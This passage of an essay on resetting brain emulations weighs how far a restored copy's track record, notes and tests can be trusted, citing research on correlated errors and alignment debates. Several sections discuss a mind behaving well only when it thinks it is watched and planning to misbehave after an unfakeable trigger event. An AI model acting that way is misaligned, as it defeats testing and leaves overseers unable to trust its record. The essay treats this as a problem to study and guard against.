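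In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment with the second application that ran from September to November 2018. The tasks came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that need a computer program to solve. The organisers estimated that one player working alone would take 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Each player had ten minutes, then handed a shared document and the unfinished code to someone who had seen none of it. The 103 volunteer programmers worked for 48 hours in total, starting 40 problems and solving four.

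The players spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, which might have been enough for one person to solve many of them. But the time varied a lot between problems, since only 25 had more than five people in the chain. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced relay players are probably less efficient than people working alone. They did not compare the two rigorously, and they think players might improve as they learned to divide the work.

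How the chains failed is more informative than the score. One participant remembered opening a ten-page document and needing all ten minutes to read it. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, separate task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the whole problem. The longest chain had 41 players and so lasted nearly seven hours. They made substantial progress but never found a mistake in one line of the code. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes.

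Each restored Ruth would have some advantages over these players. She would know her own abbreviations and habits of thought. The participant said the relay felt like returning to one of his own projects after a break, which suggests that good notes might help her more than they help strangers. Her runs could also be longer than ten minutes. But the 41 players had different backgrounds, so any of them might have known something that exposed the mistake, while 41 Ruths restored from one checkpoint would tend to overlook the same things.

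The more each new Ruth has to read, the longer a run needs to be. The table gives the share of a run's working hours left for new work after she has read her notes.

| Time needed to read the notes | Run of 1 hour | Run of 8 hours | Run of 40 hours | Run of 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 83% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2 hours | none | 75% | 95% | over 99% |
| 10 hours | none | none | 75% | 98% |
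| 40 hours | none | none | none | 92% |

The company may as well reset Ruth every day if she can be briefed in ten minutes, but it has to let her run for months if she needs a working week to catch up. It could avoid the repeated reading by using Shulman's method, which is to save her once she has read the notes and start later runs from that saved state. However, the table assumes that she understands whatever she reads, and she may not.

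People may be able to check work in small pieces even where they couldn't do it that way. In a later experiment by the same organisation, each participant saw a single step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. Participants could still catch some of the false claims, because one of the steps looked implausible on its own. This only works if the error is visible within a single step. A Ruth with an hour could spot a relay setting that is wrong for any network, but not one that is wrong only because of a decision made in March.

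### Ideas that take longer than a run

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed training an AI system to imitate a group of short-lived workers, each of whom behaves as a particular person would over, say, a day. A worker with a hard question can ask other workers simpler questions, and they can do the same. In one of his examples, a worker who doesn't know whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, is told 360 grams of salt and two kilograms of sugar, and reports that sugar is about six times more soluble. The trained system then becomes the worker in a new, more capable group.

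The runs are short for a different reason from Ruth's. A trainer can collect many examples of what a person does in a day but few that cover a year. Still, the workers start from the same state and forget everything when they stop, so the same question arises about what notes and messages can pass on.

Christiano himself raised a case that he called a hard problem. Suppose the workers must write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each has only a day and none has ever encountered calculus. There may be no way to teach any of them the theory in that time. The understanding would have to be spread across many workers, who would together have to write correct sentences about a theory that none of them understood.

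Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in a critique that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published with Christiano's replies. He imagined workers who start the day knowing arithmetic and can reach algebra by the evening, and asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. A library of notes doesn't obviously help, since each new worker starts from arithmetic and runs out of time at algebra. The workers could follow written instructions without understanding them, as clerks could carry out a computer program by hand, but the thinking would then happen in the program.

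Yudkowsky's real concern was trust. If good people carry out steps they don't understand, their goodness doesn't affect the result, because they can't tell whether the method serves a good purpose or a bad one. The same applies to Ruth. The company trusts her to refuse a dangerous design, but she can refuse only if she recognises the danger. If the company splits a design into pieces so small that no Ruth understands the whole, its thirty engineers are still honest, but none of them knows enough to object.

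Christiano replied that bad aims come from specific pressures in how a system searches for solutions, and that he hopes to combine the workers without introducing any of those pressures. He did not claim that a group of good workers is automatically good, and he agreed that the plan has failed if the workers, however good, start a harmful search. On ability, he thinks even people with little time eventually converge on good enough answers. He saw the dispute as being about how far thinking can be divided, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

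He has also argued that any knowledge people can state formally can be divided among many short-lived workers, and that intuition mainly helps people reach the same conclusions faster. This argument suits his purposes better than the grid company's. He can accept an extremely slow group because the AI system he trains on it will imitate the result at much lower cost. The company pays for every hour that Ruth runs, and during a storm it can't wait for ten thousand copies of her to work through the formal steps.

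Yudkowsky's example is also harsher than anything Ruth would face. Nobody would choose an engineer who knew only arithmetic, and Yudkowsky conceded that the difficulty would be smaller if the workers were long-lived copies of Christiano himself. An emulation can use any new theory that it can learn within one run, starting from its saved state. If engineers develop a theory that takes Ruth three months to learn, weekly resets will prevent her from using it until the company saves a later Ruth who has learned it.

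### Knowledge that only a long run can reach

Short runs might be unable to extract some knowledge even when it is already in the checkpoint. Christiano gives an extreme example in which a person's brain contains a random function, *f*, that assigns either 0 or 1 to every possible string of bits. The only way to find the value for a string is to read it to the person, one bit per second, and listen to the answer. If no copy runs for longer than *N* seconds, the copies can together find *f* for strings of up to *N* bits, but not for longer ones. Because the function is random, the values for longer strings can't be inferred from the values for shorter ones. With one-hour runs, the limit is at most 3,600 bits, however many copies are run.

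Real brains contain no such function, but they may contain something like it. Ruth's reaction to a whole day of small irregularities in a control room might not follow from her reactions to each hour separately. Christiano thinks the importance of such a gap depends on what knowledge is missing. If it is knowledge of what people value, the system could behave cautiously, stay under human control and learn more later. He worries most about missing knowledge of how to act effectively, because competitors who had it would win.

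Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written a good deal about Christiano's plan, gives translation as a more familiar example. A skilled translator cannot state most of what she knows about two languages, and she can use it only when she sees the kind of material she learned it from, such as a sentence in its context. If someone splits the sentence into single words and gives each to a different copy of her, no copy can use her knowledge of the languages, even though each has all of it. Dai thinks the same may be true of knowing what another person wants, or how to help someone while leaving them in control.

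Christiano accepts that dividing tasks this finely loses some abilities, and hopes the group can relearn them from outside sources. Wei Dai answers that this brings back the original problem. If the group learns in large pieces, the material may corrupt it, and if it learns in small pieces, it will miss any knowledge that can't be broken down that far.

The grid company faces a milder form of the same choice when it sets the length of Ruth's runs. The translator's problem arises from dividing her work into pieces smaller than its natural unit, and an emulation's employer need not divide the work so finely. A Ruth who runs for a week can read an entire protection scheme and apply all twenty years of her experience to it. A Ruth who is reset every hour and sees one relay at a time may perform like a much less experienced engineer, even though the company has erased nothing from before Monday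 morning.

### Notes that carry drift forward

One objection to "Resetting Gandhi-Einstein" was that notes can carry a change in values from run to run. The relay players' faulty line of code was an ordinary mistake, but it outlasted everyone who worked on it. A change in values could persist in the same way if one Ruth left a note for the next not to bother reporting near misses at one substation.

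A simple model shows how much Ruth's drift depends on her notes. Suppose each run moves her values by a distance *d*, always in the same direction, and that by reading the notes, the next Ruth takes on a fraction *k* of the last one's distance from the checkpoint. After *n* runs, her distance from the checkpoint is *d*(1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹). If the notes carry no values, *k* is zero and she is never more than *d* from the checkpoint. If *k* is 0.5, her distance approaches a limit of 2*d*, and if *k* is 0.9, the limit is 10*d*. After 250 daily runs with *k* at 0.9, she would have about ten days' drift, compared with 250 days' drift if she had never been reset.

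In this model, even very persuasive notes leave the company much better off than no resets, as long as *k* stays below one. If *k* is above one, the resets make things worse. That could happen if each Ruth finds her predecessor's argument slightly more convincing than her predecessor did. With *k* at 1.01, she would end the 250 runs with about 1,100 days' worth of drift. Real changes would not all point in the same direction, and nobody knows what *k* would be for any actual person. Ruth might be easy to persuade, since she would recognise the author as herself and assume that yesterday's Ruth had good reasons.

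The company can read the notes in a way it cannot read Ruth's synapses, so a change that has to pass through plain English is easier to catch than one that stays in her head. It could have an engineer from outside the project review each handover, or allow only measurements, settings and test results. Strict limits like these would lower *k*, but they would also exclude the warning about the contractor who finishes a week late.

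Explanations don't always help either. Goldhaber and Evans cite an experiment in which people took turns improving the use of a tool, and each could pass only limited information to the next. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because it discouraged them from trying things. A Ruth who inherits a confident account of why one substation's alarms are harmless may likewise stop investigating them. But if the notes leave out the reasons, she can't judge whether the advice is sound. The relay player did best with a task he could carry out without understanding the problem, but a Ruth whose values have drifted could also pass on the change most easily through an instruction of that kind.

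## Whether a track record survives a reset

When the grid company resets Ruth, she forgets how she behaved, but the company still has records of the settings she chose, the alarms she answered and the near misses she reported. It is less clear whether those records describe the engineer who starts work after the reset.

Trusting someone can involve loyalty, promises and much else. In the weakest sense, the company trusts Ruth if it has enough evidence to predict that she will behave well. A supervisor deciding whether to leave her in charge overnight needs at least that much evidence.

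### The stranger argument

A short argument suggests that a reset destroys even this kind of trust:

1. People trust a worker because of her record.
2. The record belongs to the mind that made it.
3. A reset removes that mind.
4. So the restored emulation is a stranger.

Roughly speaking, trust rests on a record. Passengers trust pilots they have never heard of only because an airline has examined those pilots, and an examination is a short record made on purpose. The company has a longer record of Ruth because it knows about her twenty years of work before the scan. Even if it lost every file on her runs, she would not be a complete stranger, provided the emulation is faithful.

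The record is about Ruth, but other people keep it and use it, so the argument is wrong to claim that it belongs to the mind that made it. If a colleague loses his memory of the past year to a concussion, the people who worked with him still have their reasons for thinking him honest. To predict what he will do, they need to know whether he still resembles the man they observed, and his memory of the year is only part of that resemblance.

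A restored emulation resembles her former self more exactly than any human could, because every run starts from the same saved state. When the company watches Ruth deal with a fault in the first hour of a run, it learns how the Monday checkpoint responds to such a fault. The next run will start from that checkpoint, so the company knows a good deal about how she will handle a similar fault, even though she keeps nothing from the earlier run.

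The longer a run lasts, the more of the mind that made the record a reset removes. Ruth is almost the same person after an hour as she was at the checkpoint, but after six months she is not, and some of her good conduct may have depended on how she changed in that time. For instance, she checked drawings carefully after her mistake on the wind farm. The restored Ruth doesn't remember that mistake, so a supervisor who expects the same care from her will be disappointed.

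The company can avoid this mistake by recording how long the run had lasted at each observation. Observations from late in a run are still useful because they show what the checkpoint tends to turn into. If five separate runs all started leaving out near misses in the fifth month, the company would know that Monday's Ruth tends to develop this habit, which no first-hour test could have revealed.

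### Fixed and changing minds

A continuing emulation has the opposite problem. She remembers her record and can explain it, but she changes a little with every task, so her past conduct is evidence about a slightly different mind. Suppose each day of her conduct becomes 1% less informative with every working day that passes. Her whole past is then worth at most 100 fresh days of observation, no matter how long she has worked. At 0.1% a day, the limit is 1,000 days. Both rates are invented, and a settled adult may change more slowly still. By contrast, a thousand runs from one checkpoint remain equally good evidence about that checkpoint as they age. If the company moves the checkpoint forward, it has to ask how much of the old record still applies.

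The fixed mind is also more predictable when it behaves badly. A continuing Ruth who trips the wrong breaker will probably be more careful next time. The restored Ruth is likely to make the same mistake whenever the same situation arises, unless someone warns her. The company can plan around a fault it knows about, for example by giving switching work to someone else. So a thorough record of the checkpoint helps the company predict how she will behave, though she may behave badly.

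### A thousand clean runs

Even if the company watched 1,000 one-hour runs and saw no serious failure, Ruth could still fail seriously in a later run. Eypasch and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a similar warning in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died because the surgeon had injured a major blood vessel. Given the number of patients in each series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

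They used a rule that the statistician James Hanley published in 1983. If Ruth fails in a fraction *p* of her runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty. When *n* is more than about 30, this rate is very close to 3/*n*. It is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so the real rate may be far lower.

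For 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 0.3%. That would be reassuring for a person who does the job once a week, but emulations can work in very large numbers. At that rate, there could be as many as 3,000 failures in a million runs, and a thousand copies working around the clock at human speed would complete a million one-hour runs in six weeks. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need three million clean runs.

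If the original Ruth worked 250 days a year for twenty years without a serious failure, those 5,000 days put her failure rate below 0.06% per day. With 5,000 copies of her, the company could observe that many working days in one day, which no employer can do with a single human worker.

The 3/*n* rule uses only the runs themselves. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback criticise this apparent caution and recommend using everything the assessor already knows. Suppose that 2% of engineers with Ruth's background would hide a near miss when it suited them, and that these engineers hide one in ten. If Ruth reports all of her first twenty near misses, the probability that she is one of them falls from 2% to about 0.25%. The runs alone would be compatible with her hiding up to 14% of near misses.

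Most of that reassurance comes from knowledge about engineers in general, so it would apply to a human stranger with the same training. People therefore know more about strangers than the stranger argument implies. But the 2% would come from experience of human engineers, and it may not apply to Ruth in her unfamiliar surroundings.

### Failures that come in bursts

The rule also assumes that each run is independent of the others. Engineers often make the same assumption when they test safety software, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Salako and Zhao (2022) write in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that engineers typically justify the assumption on the grounds that emergencies are rare and that the software and its surroundings are effectively "reset" between them.

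Ruth satisfies half of this condition unusually well. Apart from any notes, nothing that happens to her in one run can affect the next, whereas a continuing emulation might make a second mistake because the first had rattled her. But resetting Ruth doesn't change the weather, so if a heatwave exposes a gap in her knowledge, it does so in every run that week.

Salako and Zhao use a model with two numbers, the overall failure rate and the probability that one failure immediately follows another. Suppose Ruth fails in 1% of runs. If her failures are independent, the probability of 1,000 clean runs is about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence that her true rate is lower. But suppose nine out of ten failures are immediately followed by another. She still fails in 1% of runs overall, but in bursts of about ten, separated by long stretches without failures. The probability of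 1,000 clean runs is then 36%, so the same record is only weak evidence of a lower rate.

A related analysis, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), concludes that the effect of assuming tests are independent ranges from almost none to far too large to ignore. It also finds, oddly, that a clean record can justify less confidence than a record with failures in it. This may be because a few scattered failures show that failures come singly, while a clean record doesn't rule out a long burst later.

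### Shared blind spots

Copies of Ruth also share any gap in her knowledge, such as not knowing that one of the lines sags in hot weather. The 3/*n* rule still holds if the company chooses its trial runs at random from all the work she will later do, because some trials would then involve hot weather and reveal the gap. The rule does not hold if all 1,000 trials take place in one mild spring.

Medical researchers have a standard correction for this problem. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a trial in which four doctors each recruited 32 patients. Patients of the same doctor tend to be alike, so each additional one provides less new information. A correlation, *r*, measures this likeness. It is 0 if patients of the same doctor are no more alike than patients of different doctors, and 1 if all patients of one doctor give identical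 responses. With *r* at only 0.017, the 128 patients provided as much information as 84 independent ones.

If all of Ruth's runs belong to one group, then under the same correction *n* runs count as about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent runs.

| Number of runs | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.001 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 50 | 17 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 20 | 5 |
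| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 20 | 5 |

At *r* = 0.05, 1,000 runs count as about 20 independent runs, and the upper bound on Ruth's failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 14%. A million runs would barely improve it, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 20 here. This is a rough illustration, because statisticians designed the correction for averages rather than for bounding the rate of a failure nobody has seen, and real runs would not all be equally alike.

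Nobody knows what *r* would be for an emulation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of different human forecasters. The errors of copies of one person should correlate more than that on the same question and less on very different ones. A value of 0.05 is therefore not especially pessimistic for a thousand runs on similar work.

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from language models, which people already restart repeatedly from one saved state. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 models 529 questions that can only be answered by estimation. The classic example is how many piano tuners work in a city. Each model answered each question about 350 times. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were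 worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

The separate answers did not influence one another, but the model made the same mistake on a question each time it started. These were fairly small models, and a human mind may vary more from one attempt to the next. Still, if thirty runs of Ruth give the same answer to a question, the company has learned mainly that Ruth gives that answer.

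It would learn more by spreading its trials over different situations. If it starts twenty copies in each of fifty unrelated situations, and the figure of 0.906 applies to copies in the same situation, each group of twenty is worth about 1.1 runs, and the whole thousand about 55. One copy in each of a thousand unrelated situations would be worth the full thousand. Killip and colleagues similarly advise medical researchers to recruit more doctors before recruiting more patients per doctor.

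Letting the copies talk doesn't remove a shared error. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate reduced the disagreement between copies of a model by 93% but left their shared error unchanged. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes starting several copies of a judge and having them discuss a hard case. Discussion might help if the copies had received different evidence. Otherwise, they would probably end up agreeing, and the institution might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

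Even minds with different origins can share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

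So the company might do better to have another engineer check Ruth's work, but it is unclear how different that engineer would have to be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they have the same developer or underlying design, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. An engineer who trained at another university but read the same textbooks might share many of Ruth's blind spots.

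Experiments with people suggest that skill makes the problem worse. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) briefly showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. Averaging several estimates by the same person improved accuracy for untrained participants. Participants who had practised with feedback were much more accurate, but averaging their own estimates no longer helped, because they gave nearly the same answer each time. Averaging estimates from different people still improved accuracy.

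Time also helps. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people guessed the answers to general knowledge questions twice. Averaging the two guesses helped more if the second came three weeks after the first, presumably because people had partly forgotten their earlier reasoning. A continuing emulation could leave a decision for three weeks and return to it in a different frame of mind. If the company restarts Ruth's Monday checkpoint three weeks later, no time has passed for her, so she doesn't get this benefit.

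A shared blind spot destroyed Ariane 5, a European rocket, on its first flight in June 1996. The rocket had two identical units for measuring its position and movement, so that if one failed, the other could take over. Both stopped almost simultaneously about 37 seconds into the flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), each unit's software tried to convert a number it could not handle, and then shut the unit down. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which rarely strike two units at once. But the hardware in both units was working, and the backup gave no protection because it ran the same software.

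### Work outside the record

The software that failed on Ariane 5 had worked well on Ariane 4. The failure came from a function that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off, which the engineers had kept partly because they saw no reason to change something that worked. But nobody had tested the units that ran the software against the new rocket's flight path, and the main simulations of the whole flight used other software in their place. The inquiry board wrote that there was "a definite risk" in treating earlier use as proof that the equipment was fit for the new launcher.

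Ruth's thousand clean runs may likewise have used relays that the company has since replaced, or taken place in a summer without a heatwave. If Ruth had run continuously, she would also be meeting a heatwave for the first time, but she would at least have seen the grid change in the months before. The company can list the conditions that each run covered, as the inquiry board said makers of critical equipment should, and treat anything outside the list as new.

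The record is also thin for long runs. The company may have watched Ruth's first hour a thousand times but her sixth month only three times. With three clean observations, the approximation 3/*n* no longer works, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63%. If the company wants to let Ruth run for six months, her thousand clean hours are evidence about the start of the run, but provide very little evidence about the later months. Adding the hours together doesn't help, because a thousand separate first hours are not the same as six months of continuous work.

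Higher stakes cause a different problem. Suppose someone offers Ruth a large bribe to misconfigure a substation, or she discovers that an honest report would get her supervisor fired. If no earlier run contained anything like this, the company knows only how she behaves when she has little reason to be dishonest. A dishonest engineer who was waiting for a large enough bribe would have the same record until the offer came. This limit applies to human colleagues too, since most people are never offered a large bribe.

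### Testing many copies

The owner of a checkpoint can try to fill these gaps. Ruth's company can start two copies of her and open each interview with a different question. An employer interviewing a human candidate never learns how she would have answered a different opening question, because she remembers the first one.

Shulman suggests putting copies of a saved emulation through thorough psychological tests and staged situations, while observing the emulation software directly. *AGI and Lock-in* imagines testers holding many thousands of conversations with copies of one person, each with a different partner. Some copies would be under great stress, others relaxed, and some would live for years in different environments. Software would monitor their brain activity for signs of emotion or lying. According to the paper, the conversations and long simulations alone would give an excellent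 understanding of the person's goals and behaviour.

They may be right about an ordinary person in situations that testers can think of. Such a programme is valuable for the variety of its tests, since a thousand polite interviews would be worth little more than a few. The paper suggests staging crises more often than routine work, and making the tests more severe and costly only if there are grounds for suspicion. It warns of severe ethical problems with some kinds of testing as well as with resets. If emulations can suffer, copies deliberately put under stress would suffer for the sake of the record.

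An emulation may behave well only because she thinks someone is watching. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that testers at least as capable as the mind they are testing should be able to find and remove any clue that would give the test away. Resets would help the testers, because they improve with each attempt while Ruth can't remember previous tests and so can't learn to recognise them. If a disloyal Ruth knows that most of her runs are tests but can't tell which ones, she has a reason to behave well in the real ones too.

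But testers cannot stage everything. A convincing year of ordinary work takes a year of computing for each copy, plus more computing to simulate the people around her. Other events are easy to recognise but practically impossible to fake, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that nobody can yet solve. A mind that planned to misbehave only after such an event would pass every test. The paper proposes supervising a mind closely whenever something clearly unprecedented happens, or looking for the plan in its internal workings. The second method would be difficult with an emulation if brains remain as poorly understood as Hanson expects.

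The material that changed the mind being tested may also change the testers exposed to it. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that if even a few unaffected testers raise the alarm, the institution should reset both the testers and the mind they tested. That protects the testers' values but erases their memory of what went wrong, so they would need to write it down beforehand.

Luck can distort test results, as it can when a company picks its most successful copy as a template. If a thousand candidate checkpoints each fail in 1% of runs, about 49 of them will get through 300 tests without a failure, and applying the 3/*n* rule will wrongly make those 49 look better than the rest. To correct for this, testers can choose the checkpoint first, then test it again on new situations and count only the second set of results. This is easy with copies, but employers of humans can rarely do it.

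The four kinds of worker in the table leave observers with different evidence, and different ways to go wrong.

| Worker | What observers know | How the evidence could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | How people with similar training usually behave, plus an interview and perhaps some references | She may be untypical, and the people who recommend her choose what to mention |
| A restored emulation | How many runs behaved after starting from exactly her present state, plus the original person's career | All the runs may share a blind spot, the next job may be longer, newer or more important than those in the record, and some of the good conduct may have come from a later state that the company discarded |
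| A continuing emulation | Her own conduct up to yesterday, including long projects and how she responded to her mistakes | She may have changed since much of the record was made, especially if she runs fast |
| A long-known colleague | Years of conduct in a shared world, including moments when she did not expect anyone to notice | She has lived only one life, may never have faced a serious temptation, and may have changed too slowly for her friends to see |

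## Promises, sanctions and trust without shared memory

The grid company's records may let it predict what Ruth will do, but people can predict the behaviour of others without trusting them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he didn't keep to his routine for their sake. For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their good will, giving them an opportunity to do harm and expecting them not to take it.

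A company that knows from a thousand runs that Ruth reports near misses can rely on her to report them. If it leaves her alone at the controls because it thinks she cares about the people on the other end of the wires, it also trusts her. A reset doesn't remove that care, since she already had it when her state was saved at nine o'clock on Monday. She also doesn't need to remember people to wish them well. Baier points out that travellers trust complete strangers to give them honest directions.

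A reset does remove the good will that grows between particular people. Suppose Omar has worked 200 night shifts beside Ruth in the control room, and once stayed six hours late to help her restore a substation. Ruth remembers none of this and introduces herself to him every evening. She treats him decently, as she would anyone, but she isn't grateful to him, and she has no more reason to take a risk for him than for a stranger.

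This loss is more serious on the account of trust that the political theorist Russell Hardin gives in *Internet Capital* (2004). He thinks most trust is "encapsulated interest". Omar trusts a colleague in this way if the two of them regularly do things for each other and he is confident that she values the relationship enough to want it to continue. She then has her own reasons to take his interests into account. After the next reset, Ruth won't know that she and Omar had a relationship, so a wish to preserve it can't influence her. Hardin accepts that people sometimes trust others because of their character or moral commitments, but he thinks this is much less common. Trust in an emulation that forgets every meeting would have to rest mostly on those grounds.

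### Promises and warnings

Ruth promises a repair crew that she will keep a power line switched off until they phone her. The company resets her while the crew is still up the pylon. The new Ruth knows nothing about the promise, and could kill someone by switching the line back on.

Human control room staff have the same problem at every shift change, and they solve it by writing things down. An engineer coming on duty keeps the promises the last one made to crews. Ruth could do the same with her own handover notes, and for a promise like this one, a reset need not be more dangerous than a shift change.

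If Ruth has been reset and her notes don't mention a promise, she can't tell whether Omar is lying when he says that she agreed yesterday to recommend him for promotion. Even a note in her own style would prove only that some copy of her wrote it. The company could have started ten copies, worded the request differently for each, and kept the note that suited it best.

Resets fully preserve a promise that Ruth and the company make just before the company saves her, because every later run wakes up remembering it as something that happened minutes ago. Ruth might promise to report near misses even when a report would embarrass her supervisor, and the company might promise never to run more than a hundred copies of her. People's memories of their promises fade over the years, but Ruth would remember this one as clearly in the ten-thousandth run as in the first. However, she can't renegotiate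 it for later runs unless the company saves her again. If a hundred copies turn out to be too few during a storm, she can agree to more, but without a new save, the next Ruth will remember only the original limit.

Warnings need writing down as well. If a supervisor reprimands Ruth for skipping a safety check, the effect lasts only until the reset.

### Punishing someone who can't remember

The company could also punish the new Ruth for what the old one did. John Locke's account of personal identity in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* counts against this, because he held that a person is responsible for a past action only if their consciousness extends back to it. He wrote that punishing Socrates awake for thoughts he had only been conscious of while asleep would be like punishing one twin for what the other did. Tuesday's Ruth and Wednesday's Ruth are even more like twins than Socrates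 awake and asleep, because both began as the same Monday Ruth and neither remembers the other's day.

Locke thought human courts could punish a man for what he did while drunk, even if he claimed to remember nothing, because the court could prove he did it and he couldn't prove he had forgotten. That reasoning doesn't apply to Ruth, because the company erased her memory itself and has the log to prove it. On Locke's view, it would be unjust to dock her pay for yesterday's mistake. The company could still take her off switching work, since that only requires believing she might make the same mistake again.

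A rule that nobody answers for forgotten acts would be easy to exploit. Ruth could steal from the company at four o'clock, knowing that by seven there would be nobody left to blame. Hanson expects stored copies to help courts establish what an emulation knew and intended, so a court might deal with such a theft by restarting an archived copy of Ruth saved just after it, who would remember the theft and could answer for it. No existing law has had to settle whether the court may then punish that copy, whose run the company would ordinarily have ended hours earlier.

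### Cooperation when a run is about to end

Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study when the threat of retaliation stops people from cheating. Suppose Ruth and the company deal with each other many times, and each time both choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gains 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the other gains nothing. The company announces that if Ruth ever cheats, it will never cooperate with her again.

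Let *w* be the weight Ruth gives to the next dealing compared with the present one, allowing for the chance that it never happens. If she always cooperates, she gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). If she cheats now, she gets 5 now and 1 in each later dealing, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so the threat works if she gives the next dealing at least half the weight of this one.

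Higher stakes make the condition harder to meet. If Ruth could gain 50 instead of 5 by cheating, *w* would have to be at least 0.96. Hardin similarly notes that even people in lasting relationships don't trust one another with very large sums. Few would sell their house in return for twenty years of monthly payments that no court would enforce.

A Ruth who expects the company to end her run after this dealing, and who cares only about what she herself will experience, has a *w* of zero. No threat about what happens later can affect her. Giving her several dealings doesn't help if she knows which will be the last. She has nothing to lose by cheating in that one, and the company, expecting this, will cheat too. Neither then has any reason to cooperate in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier dealing.

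The outcome is different if she doesn't know when the reset will come. If each dealing has a 10% chance of being her last, *w* can be as high as 0.9, well above the threshold, although she still has only ten dealings on average. An employer who relies on this kind of incentive should therefore reset at unpredictable times instead of every evening at six.

Ruth may also care about the copies who come after her. Suppose the company punishes one Ruth's cheating by refusing to cooperate with any later run from the same checkpoint. She gains 2 by cheating today, and each later Ruth loses 2 in every dealing. If there will be 1,000 later runs with one dealing each, their losses outweigh her gain as long as she cares about each later copy more than a thousandth as much as she cares about herself. That is very little concern to expect from someone whose later copies share all her memories up to Monday.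 But she has to believe the company would carry out the punishment, and the company would also give up 2 in every dealing to punish engineers who had done nothing.

Real people don't usually stay honest by comparing sums like these, and the company presumably chose Ruth because she doesn't. The model is more useful for choosing whom to copy. An employer can get tolerable work out of a selfish person who will still be there next year, but resetting that person every night removes most of their reasons to behave.

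### A reputation shared by all copies

Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a "clan". He expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins. He also expects clans to negotiate over jobs, share finances and take legal liability for their members. A clan's reputation would help the clan and an employer trust each other. The clan might also buy a stake in the firm, so that it would lose money if the firm did badly.

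This would supply much of what Ruth lacks. She may have only an hour left, but her clan may have centuries, and some of its members would be continuing emulations who remember every job. They could record what each copy has promised, compensate anyone a copy has cheated, and refuse to work for an employer who has treated copies badly. A customer would then be dealing with something more like a family firm than a single engineer who doesn't remember past jobs.

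Sharing a reputation also has a drawback. If every Ruth suffers when one is caught falsifying a test, the others have an incentive to prevent it, but also to cover it up. The penalty also cannot last forever. If 5,000 Ruths each complete one run a day, and one run in 10,000 contains a serious lapse, somebody in the clan will commit one every other day on average. Customers who permanently refused to hire from the clan after a single lapse would have nobody left to hire within a week.

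Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found the same weakness in a model of people dealing with strangers on the internet. In each round, the model pairs people at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and everybody can see the past behaviour of every user name. In theory, people can enforce cooperation by all stopping as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake, such as pressing the wrong key, ends cooperation for good. If people can't change their names, a much milder rule is enough. Everyone refuses to cooperate with the culprit in the next round, and then forgives them. For Ruth's clan, the equivalent might be to suspend the checkpoint involved for a limited time.

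### Names that are easy to discard

Friedman and Resnick were mainly interested in what happens when people can change their names freely. A cheat can then return under a new name and look like an honest newcomer. They cite a woman who joined an online support group for people with eating disorders and invented a story about an abusive boyfriend. When the members found out and drove her away, she turned up in other groups claiming new illnesses.

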